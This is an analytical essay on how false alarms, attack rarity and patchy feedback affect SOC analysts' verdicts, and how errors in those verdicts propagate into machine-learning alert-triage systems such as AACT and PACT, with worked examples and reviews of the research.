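| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 25 | 26 |
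| True alarms escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| True alarms escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Escalations that were correct, median | 80% | 33% |
| All verdicts correct, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Minutes for the whole task, median | 13.4 | 18.8 |

The difference in true alarms escalated was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that more false alarms made participants slower and their escalations less precise. They suggest that a detector with "only" 50% false alarms would make analysts significantly more accurate.

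But precision would have dropped about this much even if both groups had told true alarms from false ones equally well. The averages imply that people in the 50% group escalated about 28% of false alarms. Someone who escalated false alarms at that rate and still caught 78% of true ones would, given seven true alarms and 43 false ones, escalate about 5.5 true alarms and 12 false ones on average. About 31% of those escalations would be correct, close to the 33% in the experiment. The 86% group escalated a slightly smaller share of its false alarms, about 23%. These group averages give a d′ of roughly 1.4 for the 50% group and 1.2 for the 86% group, a small difference given how rough the calculation is.

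The mix of alarms might also explain the slower pace, if false alarms take longer to check than true ones. The researchers did not compare those times.

None of this rules out an effect on judgement. Each person in the 86% group saw only seven true alarms, so one more miss lowered that person's hit rate by 14 percentage points, and the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real difference between the groups. Even the slowest participant finished the main task in less than 32 minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about the seventh hour of a shift. Participants got faster as they went along, but the experiment can't show whether they had learned what to look for or were tiring.

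An earlier experiment by Dutt and colleagues (2012), summarised in the 2023 paper, suggests that rarity can harm judgement by limiting what people learn. One group trained on alarms of which 52% were threats, and another on alarms of which 12% were. Both groups then took the same test, in which 32% of alarms were threats. The first group caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms, which indicates higher sensitivity and not just a different criterion. Junior analysts who rarely see an attack may therefore be slow to learn what one looks like.

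### Distrust of particular alarms

Research outside security supports the idea that people develop a habit of dismissing alarms. According to studies summarised in the 2023 paper, people who hear that an alarm is right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time respond to it about that often. When they can't check the alarms, they tend to obey all of them or ignore all of them.

Analysts often face alarms that are hard to check. They complained repeatedly to Alahmadi and colleagues about commercial detectors that give a one-sentence description and whose logic is secret. One incident responder said he could not have "high respect" for such alarms. Analysts did respect alarms that combined several sources of evidence, especially when the alarms came from rules they had designed themselves.

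If analysts distrust particular detectors in this way, the resulting errors will be systematic. A SOC might handle most of its queue well and still dismiss every alert from one noisy product, including the alert for a real attack. The SOC's average accuracy would hardly show this.

The 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target is the usual example of what distrust of alarms can do. A new malware detector raised an alarm, and the company's SOC in Bangalore passed it to the SOC in Minneapolis, which did nothing. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the security team may have been sceptical of the alarm. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, describe the same failure but say the reasons are unknown, so the case is weak evidence for fatigue of any kind.

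### Rarity can push the standard either way

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave people a simulated clerical job with 300 emails, of which 60 (20%), 15 (5%) or 3 (1%) were attacks, depending on the condition. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell more and more steeply as attacks became rarer.

In the "prevalence paradox", a filter that stops most malicious emails makes the remaining ones rarer, so people become more likely to miss them. A filter that removes harmless alerts should have the opposite effect, because it makes attacks a larger share of what is left.

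The 2023 experiment found no clear drop in the share of attacks caught when true alarms fell to 14%, and its researchers suggest that detection may suffer only when attacks are very rare. That may be right, but the tasks also differed. Sawyer and Hancock's participants were doing clerical work, while the 2023 volunteers only looked for attacks. How often office workers open bad attachments may be a poor guide to how often analysts miss attacks in a queue of alerts.

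Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that rarity can also have the opposite effect. In the first of seven studies, 21 students judged whether each of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some of the students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Students for whom the share of blue dots stayed the same did not change their standard.

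The shift occurred even when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, and even when they told participants to be consistent and paid them for it. It occurred whether the decline was sudden or gradual. When blue dots became more common, the standard moved the other way and participants called fewer dots blue.

Levari and colleagues found the same pattern with more complex judgements. When threatening faces became rare, participants judged more of the neutral faces to be threatening. In another study, participants reviewed 240 research proposals as if they sat on an ethics board. They rejected more of the borderline proposals once clearly unethical ones became rare.

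The two lines of research predict opposite errors in a SOC as real attacks become rarer. If analysts behave like Sawyer and Hancock's participants, they will dismiss a larger share of the real attacks. If they behave like Levari and colleagues' participants, they will start to escalate things they used to dismiss, such as a failed login or an employee's minor breach of policy.

### Feedback makes a difference

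Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) produced both effects with the same dots in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. They analysed data from 51 people, who each judged two series of 600 dots. In each series, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200. Participants learned whether they had been right after every dot in one series, and got no feedback in the other.

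When blue dots were rare, participants became less willing to call a dot blue if they received feedback and more willing if they did not. Sensitivity (d′) hardly changed in either case, so rarity mainly shifted their criterion for calling a dot blue.

Lyu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. People without feedback can only notice that they are answering "blue" less often. They may suspect they have become too strict and compensate by calling more dots blue. People with feedback can see their mistakes. When blue dots are rare, most of the mistakes are purple dots called blue, so these people become more cautious about saying "blue".

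A second experiment, with 48 people and a range of shapes instead of colours, showed that the effect of feedback can last. People who started without feedback widened their standard as before, but those who had just finished the series with feedback kept their strict standard when the feedback stopped.

In both experiments, feedback also led people to miss even some of the most obvious targets when targets were rare. People who received feedback answered slightly faster, and Lyu and colleagues suspect that some of these misses came from deciding too soon. If analysts do the same, a clearer definition of "malicious" won't be enough, because they will still miss some attacks that clearly fit it.

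Feedback does not explain every result. Lyu and colleagues cite a fingerprint-matching study in which examiners who received feedback missed more matches when matches were rare. Without feedback, rarity made examiners neither more nor less willing to declare a match. No one tested whether feedback explains Sawyer and Hancock's results with emails.

### Which way would a SOC's standard move?

Analysts get patchy feedback, mostly about false alarms. If an analyst escalates a harmless alert, a senior colleague or the customer will probably say so within hours or days. One manager told Alahmadi and colleagues that his SOC reviews past tickets with customers to find alarms the customers don't really want to hear about. But if an analyst dismisses a real attack, often nobody finds out, or they find out months later when the stolen data turns up for sale.

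An analyst in this position mainly hears about needless escalations. By Lyu and colleagues' explanation, this should make analysts stricter about what they escalate, perhaps stricter than balanced feedback would, because their misses stay hidden. This is only a guess from experiments with dots and shapes. Lyu and colleagues note that nobody knows how delayed or incomplete feedback affects the standard, and most analysts get only that kind of feedback.

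Other pressures lead analysts to escalate more, such as the fear of fines in SOCs that serve outside customers or nervousness after a break-in. One participant in the 86% group of the 2023 experiment reported escalating many more alarms than seemed necessary "so that a threat would not go unnoticed".

The widening effect also depends on a change in prevalence. In Levari and colleagues' studies, people's standards didn't shift when prevalence stayed steady. So there is less reason to expect the effect in a SOC where attacks have always been rare than in one where a wave of phishing has just ended. During the wave, analysts might dismiss borderline emails that they would have escalated in a quiet month. Afterwards, they might become suspicious of ordinary newsletters.

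The share of alerts that are real threats also varies widely. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, one practitioner reported that one in 100 investigated alerts was an actual threat, while another reported 50 legitimate alerts in every 200, or 25%. The first rate is close to that in Sawyer and Hancock's rarest condition, and the second is well above the 14% at which the 2023 experiment found no clear loss of hits. These figures are self-reported, and the two practitioners may not have meant the same thing by a real alert.

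Lyu and colleagues suggest two ways to keep the standard for verdicts consistent. Supervisors could mix in cases with known answers and give immediate feedback on them, or start a session with a block in which targets are common. The first adds to the workload, and neither has a track record in SOCs.

### Evidence from working SOCs

No known study reports how the accuracy of analysts' verdicts varies with hour, shift or workload in a working SOC. Ndichu and colleagues define the decline over a shift as accuracy at the start minus accuracy after a given time. As evidence of a decline, they cite practitioners' reports and analysts' perceptions from interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues, not measured error rates. They recommend that researchers who test triage systems track performance from shift to shift.

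The rarity of attacks makes this hard to study. The alerts in Yang and colleagues' data come from only three successful attacks, far too few to compare mornings with nights. Researchers can replay recorded attacks instead, as in Eindhoven, but they would need roughly 120 early in shifts and another 120 late in shifts to have a good chance of detecting a drop in hits from 84% to 69%, as in the example above.

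Kersten and colleagues observed analysts during working hours in their Eindhoven field study, which is as close as any of these studies comes to a normal shift. But each analyst handled the 80 alerts in four lab sessions of 20, spread over a month. This suits a study of how people investigate but can't show what happens after a long run of alerts. The analysts were also all new to the job, so the study can't compare them with people who have spent years dismissing false alarms.

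A SOC could easily measure what share of alerts its analysts dismiss at each hour, but the result would be hard to interpret. Suppose analysts dismiss 95% of alerts in the afternoon and 98% at 3 a.m. The night analysts may be tired, or more of the night alerts may be harmless ones from scheduled backups. Comparing busy hours with quiet ones has a similar problem, because a real attack can cause many alerts.

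A genuine change of standard may be deliberate. Chen and colleagues designed their triage system assuming that a company's standards keep changing for good reasons. When checks show that the system has missed a threat, or its agreement with analysts drops, it retrains on the latest verdicts and discards the old cases because they might tie it to an outdated policy. That makes sense if the policy has changed, but if the analysts were just overworked that month, the old cases were a better guide than the new verdicts.

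For all four types of alert tested, the system learned to escalate every alert in the training sample that analysts had escalated. Among later alerts that analysts escalated, it still caught all of them for three types but only 81% for the fourth. New kinds of attack or a change in what analysts chose to escalate could have caused the drop, and it is hard to tell which because the analysts' verdicts were the only reference.

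### Do false positives matter to the people who handle them?

Kokulu and colleagues interviewed eight analysts and ten managers from SOCs in industries such as airlines, education and finance. All but one analyst and two managers said that false positives were not a major issue, which surprised many researchers. The paper's introduction says that none of the participants considered them a major issue, which doesn't match these figures. Far more participants worried about not knowing which devices were on their network.

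One reason may be that all the participants tuned out false positives by hand as they found them. A manager described a "pretty good cycle for tuning". Another warned that he could eliminate every false positive but would then miss some real attacks. So a SOC that has few false positives because of tuning may have missed real attacks as a result.

Alahmadi and colleagues examined this finding by surveying 20 practitioners, and their results differed. Fourteen agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and 12 agreed that most intrusion detection systems generate an overwhelming number of alerts. The survey conflicts with that finding less than it seems to, because a person can find false positives frequent without considering them a major problem, and many analysts don't count benign positives as false.

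Neither group of participants was a random sample. Kokulu and colleagues invited 57 people and interviewed 18, six of whom they recruited through a manager or analyst at the same organisation. They acknowledge that managers may have chosen which analysts took part. Alahmadi and colleagues recruited through senior staff, mostly at security companies, where analysts may handle alerts from many customers.

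Kokulu and colleagues' finding is a good reason not to assume that every SOC is overwhelmed by false alarms. It is much weaker evidence that false alarms don't harm verdicts, because an analyst who habitually dismisses a certain alert will rarely learn of the attacks that got through. Surveys in which analysts say they are exhausted are also weak evidence about verdicts, because how tired analysts feel may not match how well they judge alerts. Some of these surveys come from companies that sell triage products and so have an interest in the results.

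## What does a model learn from inconsistent verdicts?

A learning algorithm gets an alert's features and an analyst's verdict, but not the truth about the alert. The resulting model can be more reliable than the analysts who trained it or much less reliable, depending on which alerts they get wrong.

### Mistakes that do not depend on the alert

Take a group of alerts that look the same to the model, such as all the alerts from one rule on one type of server, and let p be the share that are real attacks. Suppose analysts miss attacks at rate a and wrongly escalate harmless alerts at rate b, whatever the alert. A "malicious" label can then arise in two ways:

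- The alert is an attack and the analyst catches it. The probability of this is (1 − a) × p.
- The alert is harmless and the analyst escalates it anyway. The probability of this is b × (1 − p).

With enough labels, the model learns the sum of the two:

learned probability = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = b + (1 − a − b)p

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a more general version in which error rates can differ from case to case.

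If analysts miss 10% of attacks and wrongly escalate 5% of harmless alerts, a model trained on their verdicts learns a score of 5% + 0.85p, where p is the true probability that an alert is an attack. An alert that is certainly harmless scores 5%, one with a 20% chance of being an attack scores 22%, and a certain attack scores 90%. The scores are wrong, but they still rank the alerts correctly as long as the two error rates add up to less than 100%. If they add up to exactly 100%, analysts escalate attacks and harmless alerts equally often, so the verdicts contain no information. Above 100%, the ranking reverses.

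A model can therefore rank alerts better than its teachers do, because random mistakes average out over many similar alerts. But the SOC has to adjust its threshold for escalating. Suppose it considers a missed attack 99 times as bad as a needless escalation. It should escalate any alert with more than a 1% chance of being an attack, which means any alert the model scores above 5.85%. If it left the threshold at 1%, it would escalate everything, since no alert scores below 5%.

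The right threshold changes again whenever the analysts' standard changes. If nervous analysts start to wrongly escalate 6% of harmless alerts instead of 5%, even the most harmless alert will score 6% after enough retraining. A threshold fixed at 5.85% would then send every alert in the queue to people.

The formula still holds when analysts have different standards, provided they receive alerts at random. If one wrongly escalates 2% of harmless alerts, another 8%, and each handles half the queue, the model learns as if b were 5%, a standard neither analyst applies. The arithmetic is the same if we treat conflicting labels as legitimate differences in judgement, as Chen and colleagues do. If a SOC instead assigns analysts by customer or shift, error rates differ between kinds of alert, and the formula with a single a and b no longer applies.

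Random mistakes also make learning slower. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains that random mistakes preserve the expected order of candidate models, so the most accurate model should still agree most often with the faulty labels. But the measured gaps between models shrink. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a gap in accuracy between two models looks 20% smaller, and detecting it takes about 1.6 times as many labels. If 40% are wrong, it takes about 25 times as many.

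The formula also requires a model flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Long and Servedio in which random errors make some common methods for training linear models perform little better than guessing.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose 100 of 10,000 alerts are attacks, and analysts have the same error rates as before. They catch 90 attacks and wrongly escalate 495 of the 9,900 harmless alerts. This produces 585 "malicious" labels, of which only 90, or 15%, are correct. Yet 95% of verdicts overall are correct, and the 9,415 "harmless" labels include only ten attacks.

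The malicious labels can still be useful if the 495 mistakes are spread evenly over the harmless alerts, because detectors that catch more attacks will still have a larger share of malicious labels. But a model can't reliably tell detectors apart when they fire only a few times. A detector that fires 20 times on harmless activity will get one malicious label on average, while a detector that fires 20 times and catches one attack will get about two.

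As attacks get rarer, a larger share of malicious labels are wrong. Yang and colleagues found that about one alert in 13,000 in Illinois was an attack. At that rate, about one in 720 of the same analysts' malicious labels would be correct. The Illinois analysts presumably escalated far less than 5% of harmless alerts, but even if they escalated only 0.1%, more than nine in ten of their malicious labels would be wrong.

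### Mistakes that depend on the alert

Now suppose one detector has a bad reputation, so analysts dismiss all of its alerts. It raised 50 of the 10,000 alerts, and ten of those were attacks. Analysts catch the other 90 attacks and wrongly escalate 495 harmless alerts from other detectors. They still miss 10% of attacks, wrongly escalate 5% of harmless alerts and produce 585 malicious labels, of which 90 are correct.

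| | Distrusted detector | All other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 50 | 9,950 |
| Attacks | 10 | 90 |
| True probability of attack | 20% | 0.9% |
| Learned probability, random mistakes | 22% | 5.8% |
| Learned probability, all misses on one detector | 0% | 5.9% |

The model learns that the distrusted detector's alerts are the most dangerous when the analysts' mistakes are random, but the safest when all the misses are on that detector's alerts. No threshold can fix the second case, because the model ranks the alerts in the wrong order, and another 10,000 verdicts from the same analysts would only reinforce that ranking.

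*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) calls errors "instance-dependent" when their probability varies with the individual case. In *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025), researchers corrupted the same labels ten times, using two methods. Errors that depended only on the true class fell on different cases each time, while instance-dependent errors generated with a language model kept falling on the same ones.

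Mistakes that depend on the alert can leave the ranking intact. Menon and colleagues prove that this happens if errors are most common on cases whose true probability is close to 50% and become rarer towards both extremes. The proof also requires that misses do not become more common relative to false escalations as cases become more suspicious. In an experiment with handwritten digits, they flipped labels mostly on digits that were hard to tell apart. An ordinary linear model still classified 98.5% of test digits correctly when 12% of the labels were flipped, but only 74% when 38% were flipped.

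Analysts probably do make many of their mistakes on ambiguous alerts. But neither the distrusted detector nor the Eindhoven analyst who dismissed an alert because the exchange had fewer than 50 packets fits this condition. In both cases, a belief about one kind of alert causes the mistakes, regardless of how strong the evidence in the alert is.

Menon and colleagues also consider errors whose probability varies from case to case but, for each case, is the same in both directions. A 50% threshold then still works, as long as every label is more likely to be right than wrong, but other thresholds have to be adjusted for the error rate. If a SOC wants to escalate anything above a 1% chance of attack, the right threshold would be about 3% for alerts that analysts get wrong 2% of the time and about 11% for alerts they get wrong 10% of the time. The SOC would need to know the error rate for each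 kind of alert.

Testing a model against more of the same verdicts won't expose errors it learned from them. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) reports that when the same systematic errors were in both the training and the validation labels, models seemed to perform well with up to 25% of labels wrong. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) describes a system with this weakness. Analysts add and correct labels in a database, and the system checks its accuracy against that database every day and retrains if the average falls below 90%. If all the analysts dismiss one detector's alerts, a model that does the same will pass the daily check.

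Continual retraining can also prolong the harm from a single mistake. Many systems store old cases and train on them again at each update so the model doesn't forget them. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) warns that a wrong label in this store does damage at every later update. The paper is about attackers who tamper with labels, but an honest mistake would have the same effect.

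### A large test with simulated reviewers

*Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015) reports an early large test of retraining on reviewers' labels. The researchers used 1.1 million files that people had submitted between January 2012 and June 2014 to VirusTotal, a website that runs dozens of antivirus scanners on each file. They trained an initial model on the first year's files, then trained a new model every week and tested it on the following week's files.

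Most training labels came from the antivirus scanners. If the scanners had not detected a file but the current model was confident it was malicious, the system labelled it malicious. The system sent the most suspicious of the remaining files to a reviewer, up to a daily limit, and labelled the rest harmless.

Miller and colleagues simulated the reviewers. A perfect reviewer gave each file's eventual label, which was based on scans from months later, when antivirus companies had had time to identify new malware. A file counted as malicious if at least four of 32 scanners flagged it. The researchers then measured how much malware the system detected with its threshold set to flag 0.5% of harmless files.

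| Reviews per day, on average | Malware detected |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| 10, all correct | 77% |
| 80, all correct | 89% |
| 80, by reviewers who catch 90% of malware and wrongly flag 5% of harmless files | 82% |

The imperfect reviewers had the same error rates as the analysts in our example. Miller and colleagues describe the system as robust to such mistakes, and it still did much better than with no reviews. But the mistakes erased seven of the 17 percentage points that perfect reviews had added.

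Every version was compared at the same false alarm rate, so a shifted threshold can't explain that loss. The ranking must have got worse, even though the errors were random. The formula applies to unlimited labels with identical error rates, whereas this system had 80 reviews a day and took its other labels from scanners. It also gave extra weight to reviewers' "harmless" labels, which would have increased the effect of some of their mistakes.

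The simulated mistakes depended only on whether the file was malicious. Miller and colleagues reasonably made misses more common than false alarms because malware authors try to make their files look harmless. But this also suggests that real misses would not be random. A disguise that fools one reviewer will probably fool the next, and the model would then learn that files with this disguise are safe. Miller and colleagues left the comparison with real reviewers to future work, so the 82% shows how well the system copes with random mistakes, not with mistakes that reviewers share.

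The study also used files rather than SOC alerts. It treated the scanners' later consensus as the truth, so malware that fewer than four scanners ever flagged counted as harmless.

### Labels from the future

When Miller and colleagues trained the model without reviewers, but on labels collected months later, measured detection rose from 72% to 91%. They kept the files in chronological order, so the model never trained on a file from the future, but it did train on future labels. No real system could achieve this, because those labels did not exist when the model would have needed them.

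These later labels make the task easier because much new malware escapes every scanner at first. Once someone identifies the first copy, its variants are easy to detect. A model given the later label skips the period when everyone thinks the file is harmless.

The early labels also erred mostly toward too few detections. Among files with several scans, 29.6% gained at least five detections between their first scan and their last, while only 0.25% lost that many. Faster corrections helped, but even a short delay reduced the share of malware the system caught. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it detected 76% of malware with the labels available at the time, 80% when the correct label arrived four weeks after a file first appeared, 84% when it arrived after one week, and 92% with correct labels from the start.

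SOC verdicts may have the same problem. If analysts dismiss an attack and correct the record months later, a researcher who downloads the corrected records will train on better labels than the SOC had at the time. To measure how well continual retraining works, the researcher needs to know what each verdict was each time the model was retrained.

### Ten analysts, eight rounds

*Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity* (Chung, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a case study at a large financial company, comes closer to real inconsistency. Ten employees labeled outgoing emails that might contain confidential data. The company was particularly concerned about people sending work to their private accounts. For privacy reasons, the ten employees saw details such as subject lines and attachment names, but not the text.

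An outside firm had already tried to build a detector from the company's past manual decisions, but only 4% of the emails it flagged were real anomalies. Chung and colleagues suspect that poor labels were the cause. The rarity of real anomalies could also explain the result, since it can produce many false alarms even when the labels are good.

In the new study, each analyst labelled 20 emails a round for eight rounds. Fourteen were the ones the model ranked as most suspicious, three had uncertain scores, and three were random. After each round, the researchers updated the models with the new labels. Three analysts each trained their own model. Two others did the same but swapped models halfway through. The remaining five trained one model together, and an email counted as anomalous if two of them said so. A separate team that could read the emails in full prepared the test answers.

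| Model trained by | Ranking score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 0.56 | 62% | 96% |
| Analyst 2 | 0.64 | 72% | 9% |
| Analyst 3 | 0.65 | 62% | 99% |
| First swapped model | 0.64 | 67% | 45% |
| Second swapped model | 0.61 | 62% | 94% |
| Group of five | 0.61 | 56% | 2% |

Precision is the share of flagged emails that were anomalies, and recall is the share of anomalies flagged. The ranking score, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision over all thresholds.

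The models' ranking scores were fairly similar, yet one model flagged 99% of anomalies and another flagged 2%. We would expect this if the analysts had different standards that mainly shifted the models' scores up or down. But chance could have caused much of the difference, because each model trained by a single analyst had only 160 emails from these rounds, plus a starting set of 200.

The five analysts in the group agreed less over the rounds. They had no feedback and did not discuss their answers, and Chung and colleagues suggest that some may have lost motivation. The group's model did no better than the individual analysts' models, but one group is too little evidence to conclude that several analysts are worse than one.

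The researchers also trained versions that used the analysts' confidence ratings, and all six ranking scores rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. This does not mean that confident analysts were generally right, because a model's improvement from round to round clearly followed the analyst's confidence only for Analyst 1, and the change in method also made the categories more balanced.

Analysts confirmed a growing share of the emails that the models rated most suspicious, from 16% in the first round to 31% in the last. Chung and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were improving. But the share would also have grown if analysts had become more willing to call emails anomalous.

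### Updating with perfect labels

Updating a model on correct labels can still make it worse in some respects. *PACT* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two public sets of security alerts and events, AIT-ADS and BOTSv1, assuming that analysts always gave the right answer. About 1% of the events in each test stream were malicious.

PACT starts with a trained model and monitors its scores. When the scores shift, it sends analysts a small batch of recent events to judge, half with scores closest to the threshold and half with the highest scores. It then adds a few decision trees to the model based on the analysts' answers.

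| | AIT-ADS false alarms | AIT-ADS recall | BOTSv1 false alarms | BOTSv1 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 9,532 | 82% | 27,023 | 89% |
| PACT | 5,467 | 72% | 21,271 | 89% |
| Regular updates on random events | 9,532 | 82% | 316,540 | 100% |
| Updates on random events when scores shift | 16,590 | 82% | 999,455 | 100% |
| No updates, stricter threshold | 536 | 70% | 28 | 34% |

False alarms are counted per million harmless events. Recall is the share of malicious events caught, averaged over stretches of 10,000 events that contain at least one malicious event.

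PACT cut false alarms by 43% on AIT-ADS and 21% on BOTSv1. Ndichu and colleagues report a loss of roughly ten percentage points of recall, but the comparison differs between the datasets. On AIT-ADS, PACT's recall was 72%, compared with 82% for the model that received no updates. On BOTSv1, its recall was no lower than that model's and was below only that of the two methods that used random events. One of those methods flagged about a third of all harmless events, and the other flagged nearly all of them.

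The drop on AIT-ADS is also less serious than the fall in the average makes it look. Over the whole stream, missed malicious events rose only from 41 to 45, out of about 5,700. The average fell much further because a few stretches with very little malicious activity counted as much as the busy ones. The additional misses could still matter a great deal, since an intruder may leave only a handful of traces.

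The failure on BOTSv1 shows how fragile a fixed threshold can be. The researchers set it at about six in a million and did not adjust it after updates. A small upward shift in the model's scores could push almost every event over the threshold, which is probably what happened. The labels were all correct, so better analysts would not have prevented the failure.

Real analysts would make mistakes, but choosing which events they label could limit the damage. On AIT-ADS, 216 of the 532 events that PACT selected for labeling were malicious. Analysts who miss 10% of attacks and wrongly escalate 5% of harmless events would produce about 210 malicious labels from this batch. Of those, 92% would be correct, compared with 15% of malicious labels in the ordinary queue. This assumes that the analysts' error rates stay the same, which is optimistic because half of the selected events are borderline.

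### Experiments that vary the errors

Some recent experiments put wrong labels into detectors that keep learning. In *SEED*, Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026) flipped between 10% and 80% of labels for a malware detector that they updated as new files appeared. The scores below are for the version that started with 5% of its early training files labelled. They run from 0 to 1 and summarise how well the detector recognised malware in later months.

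| Labels flipped | AndroZoo | APIGraph | BODMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 40% | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.65 |

The first two datasets contain Android apps and BODMAS contains Windows programs. With 40% of labels flipped, the detector lost more than half its score on APIGraph but less than a tenth on BODMAS, so an error rate that is safe for one detector may be disastrous for another. Amalapuram and colleagues also tested a remedy: waiting before storing new cases so that their labels have time to settle. With 80% of labels flipped at first, waiting one month for correct ones brought the APIGraph score back to 0.88, and waiting eleven months brought it to 0.85. This assumes that somebody eventually supplies the correct labels.

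*Network Intrusion Detection Adaptability under Spurious Labels* (2026) tests a detector that learns new types of attack from a few examples, with 10% to 50% of the labels wrong. Filtering out suspicious labels improved the detector's score on the new attacks by up to 52%. The method assumes the user already knows that some labels are wrong. Analysts are probably more likely to confuse similar attacks than unrelated ones, but the paper leaves errors that depend on similarity to future work.

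Both experiments vary the number of wrong labels, but research on models trained only once suggests that the kind of error matters too. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) cites a finding by Oyen and colleagues that robust models tolerate evenly spread errors, but can lose about 20% of their accuracy when 20% of labels are wrong and the mistakes favour a particular class. A better threshold might recover part of that loss, since errors that depend only on the true class don't change the ranking of examples when there are two classes.

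No known experiment with a continually updated detector has changed only which alerts are misjudged while keeping the overall error rates fixed. The public datasets used for PACT would allow such an experiment. Researchers could hide 10% of the attacks at random in one run and the same number from a single detector in another, then compare the two models after each update.

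## What happens when the model decides which alerts analysts see?

Once a SOC lets a model close alerts, the model's decisions determine which verdicts it can later learn from. A well-documented example is AACT, which the security company Sophos uses in a SOC that monitors many customers' networks. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes how the system works and how it performed over six months. Two of the three researchers work at Sophos.

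### How AACT closes alerts

AACT predicts whether an analyst would add an alert to an investigation, a collection of related evidence that Sophos sends to the customer with advice. The prediction depends mostly on what analysts have recently done with similar alerts. AACT groups alerts by the rule that raised them or by their title, such as "Unfamiliar sign-in properties". For each group, it calculates the share of alerts that analysts investigated over the past day, week and month, for that customer and for all customers combined. It calculates similar rates for the user accounts, machines and addresses named in the alert.

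A model made of many small decision trees turns these rates and a few other details into a score. AACT closes alerts that score below a threshold and sends the rest to analysts in order of priority.

The rates update within five minutes of an analyst's action, so a verdict, right or wrong, can affect the next alert long before anyone retrains the model. Turcotte and colleagues chose this design to avoid frequent retraining. The model learns once that a high recent rate is a reason to investigate, and the rates then change as analysts act.

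AACT sets the rate to 0 if analysts have handled no alerts of a category during the period, the same value it would use if they had just dismissed 500 in a row. Other inputs, such as the number of alerts that day and the share already handled, may help the model tell these situations apart. Turcotte and colleagues mention a more principled alternative, which is to start from an assumed rate and adjust it as verdicts arrive.

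### What AACT missed

Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Turcotte and colleagues report "a low false negative rate of 1.36% over millions of alerts". A false negative here is an alert that AACT closed as benign though it deserved an investigation, but they do not say what they divided by to get the rate. If they divided by all closed alerts, AACT wrongly closed about 26,000. If they divided by all alerts that deserved an investigation, the number is closer to 6,000, assuming 13% of alerts did, as in their training data. They also say the rate amounts to less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week, which could fit either reading.

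Most of these mistakes did not hide an attack, because the same event also set off other alerts that AACT passed on. AACT missed only two security events altogether, and Turcotte and colleagues attribute both to alerts that analysts had mislabelled. They acknowledge that any system that learns directly from verdicts has this weakness. Two is a minimum, since the count includes only events that somebody eventually noticed.

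When Sophos retrains the model, it leaves out the alerts that AACT closed. Otherwise each of them would count as an alert that nobody investigated, and the new model would learn to copy the old one. In the researchers' dataset of 1.2 million alerts, this removes the 729,000 that AACT had already closed. Analysts had investigated 34% of the remaining 474,000, compared with 13% of the full set.

Leaving out closed alerts creates a different problem, because the new model has few examples of the kinds of alert the old one closed. Sophos therefore diverts a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed and sends them to analysts. Each category gets an equal share of the sample, so common ones do not crowd out rare ones. The analysts' verdicts are used in later training and are also the source of the 1.36%. Because the sample gives rare categories as much weight as common ones, Turcotte and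 colleagues would have to correct for this to estimate the error rate for all closed alerts, and they do not say whether they did.

### Labels only for the cases someone examined

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues formalised this kind of gap in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In their bail example, we find out whether a defendant fails to return to court only if the judge releases them, so there are no records of what detained defendants would have done. Medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem called verification bias, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes. If doctors give the definitive test only to selected patients, estimates of diagnostic accuracy can be wrong.

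*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) uses an example from lending to explain why the gap affects only one side. If a model would reject an applicant whom a loan officer approved, the lender can check whether that person repaid. If the model would approve someone the officer rejected, there was no loan, so there is no repayment to check. Similarly, a SOC can test whether a new model would wrongly close alerts that analysts investigated, but not whether it would be right to reopen alerts that the old model closed.

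A SOC's records can be even more misleading than a bank's. A bank has no repayment record for an applicant it rejected, but Sophos labels an alert benign as soon as an analyst decides not to investigate it. The alert then has a label in the data that no investigation supports.

Lakkaraju and colleagues work around the missing outcomes with a method called contraction, which uses differences in how lenient judges are. They start with the most lenient judge, whose decisions reveal the most outcomes, and work out what would have happened if a model had detained more of the people that judge released. A SOC that assigned alerts at random could use a similar method, starting with the analyst who investigates the most alerts. But this would not help with alerts that a model closes, because no analyst sees them.

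Another standard remedy is to weight the cases. If analysts examine one in ten alerts of some kind, each examined alert counts ten times. This requires every kind of case to have some chance of getting a label, and the exact estimates in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) depend on the same condition. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the condition often fails when people select the cases, because some cases seem so clear to them that nobody ever checks.

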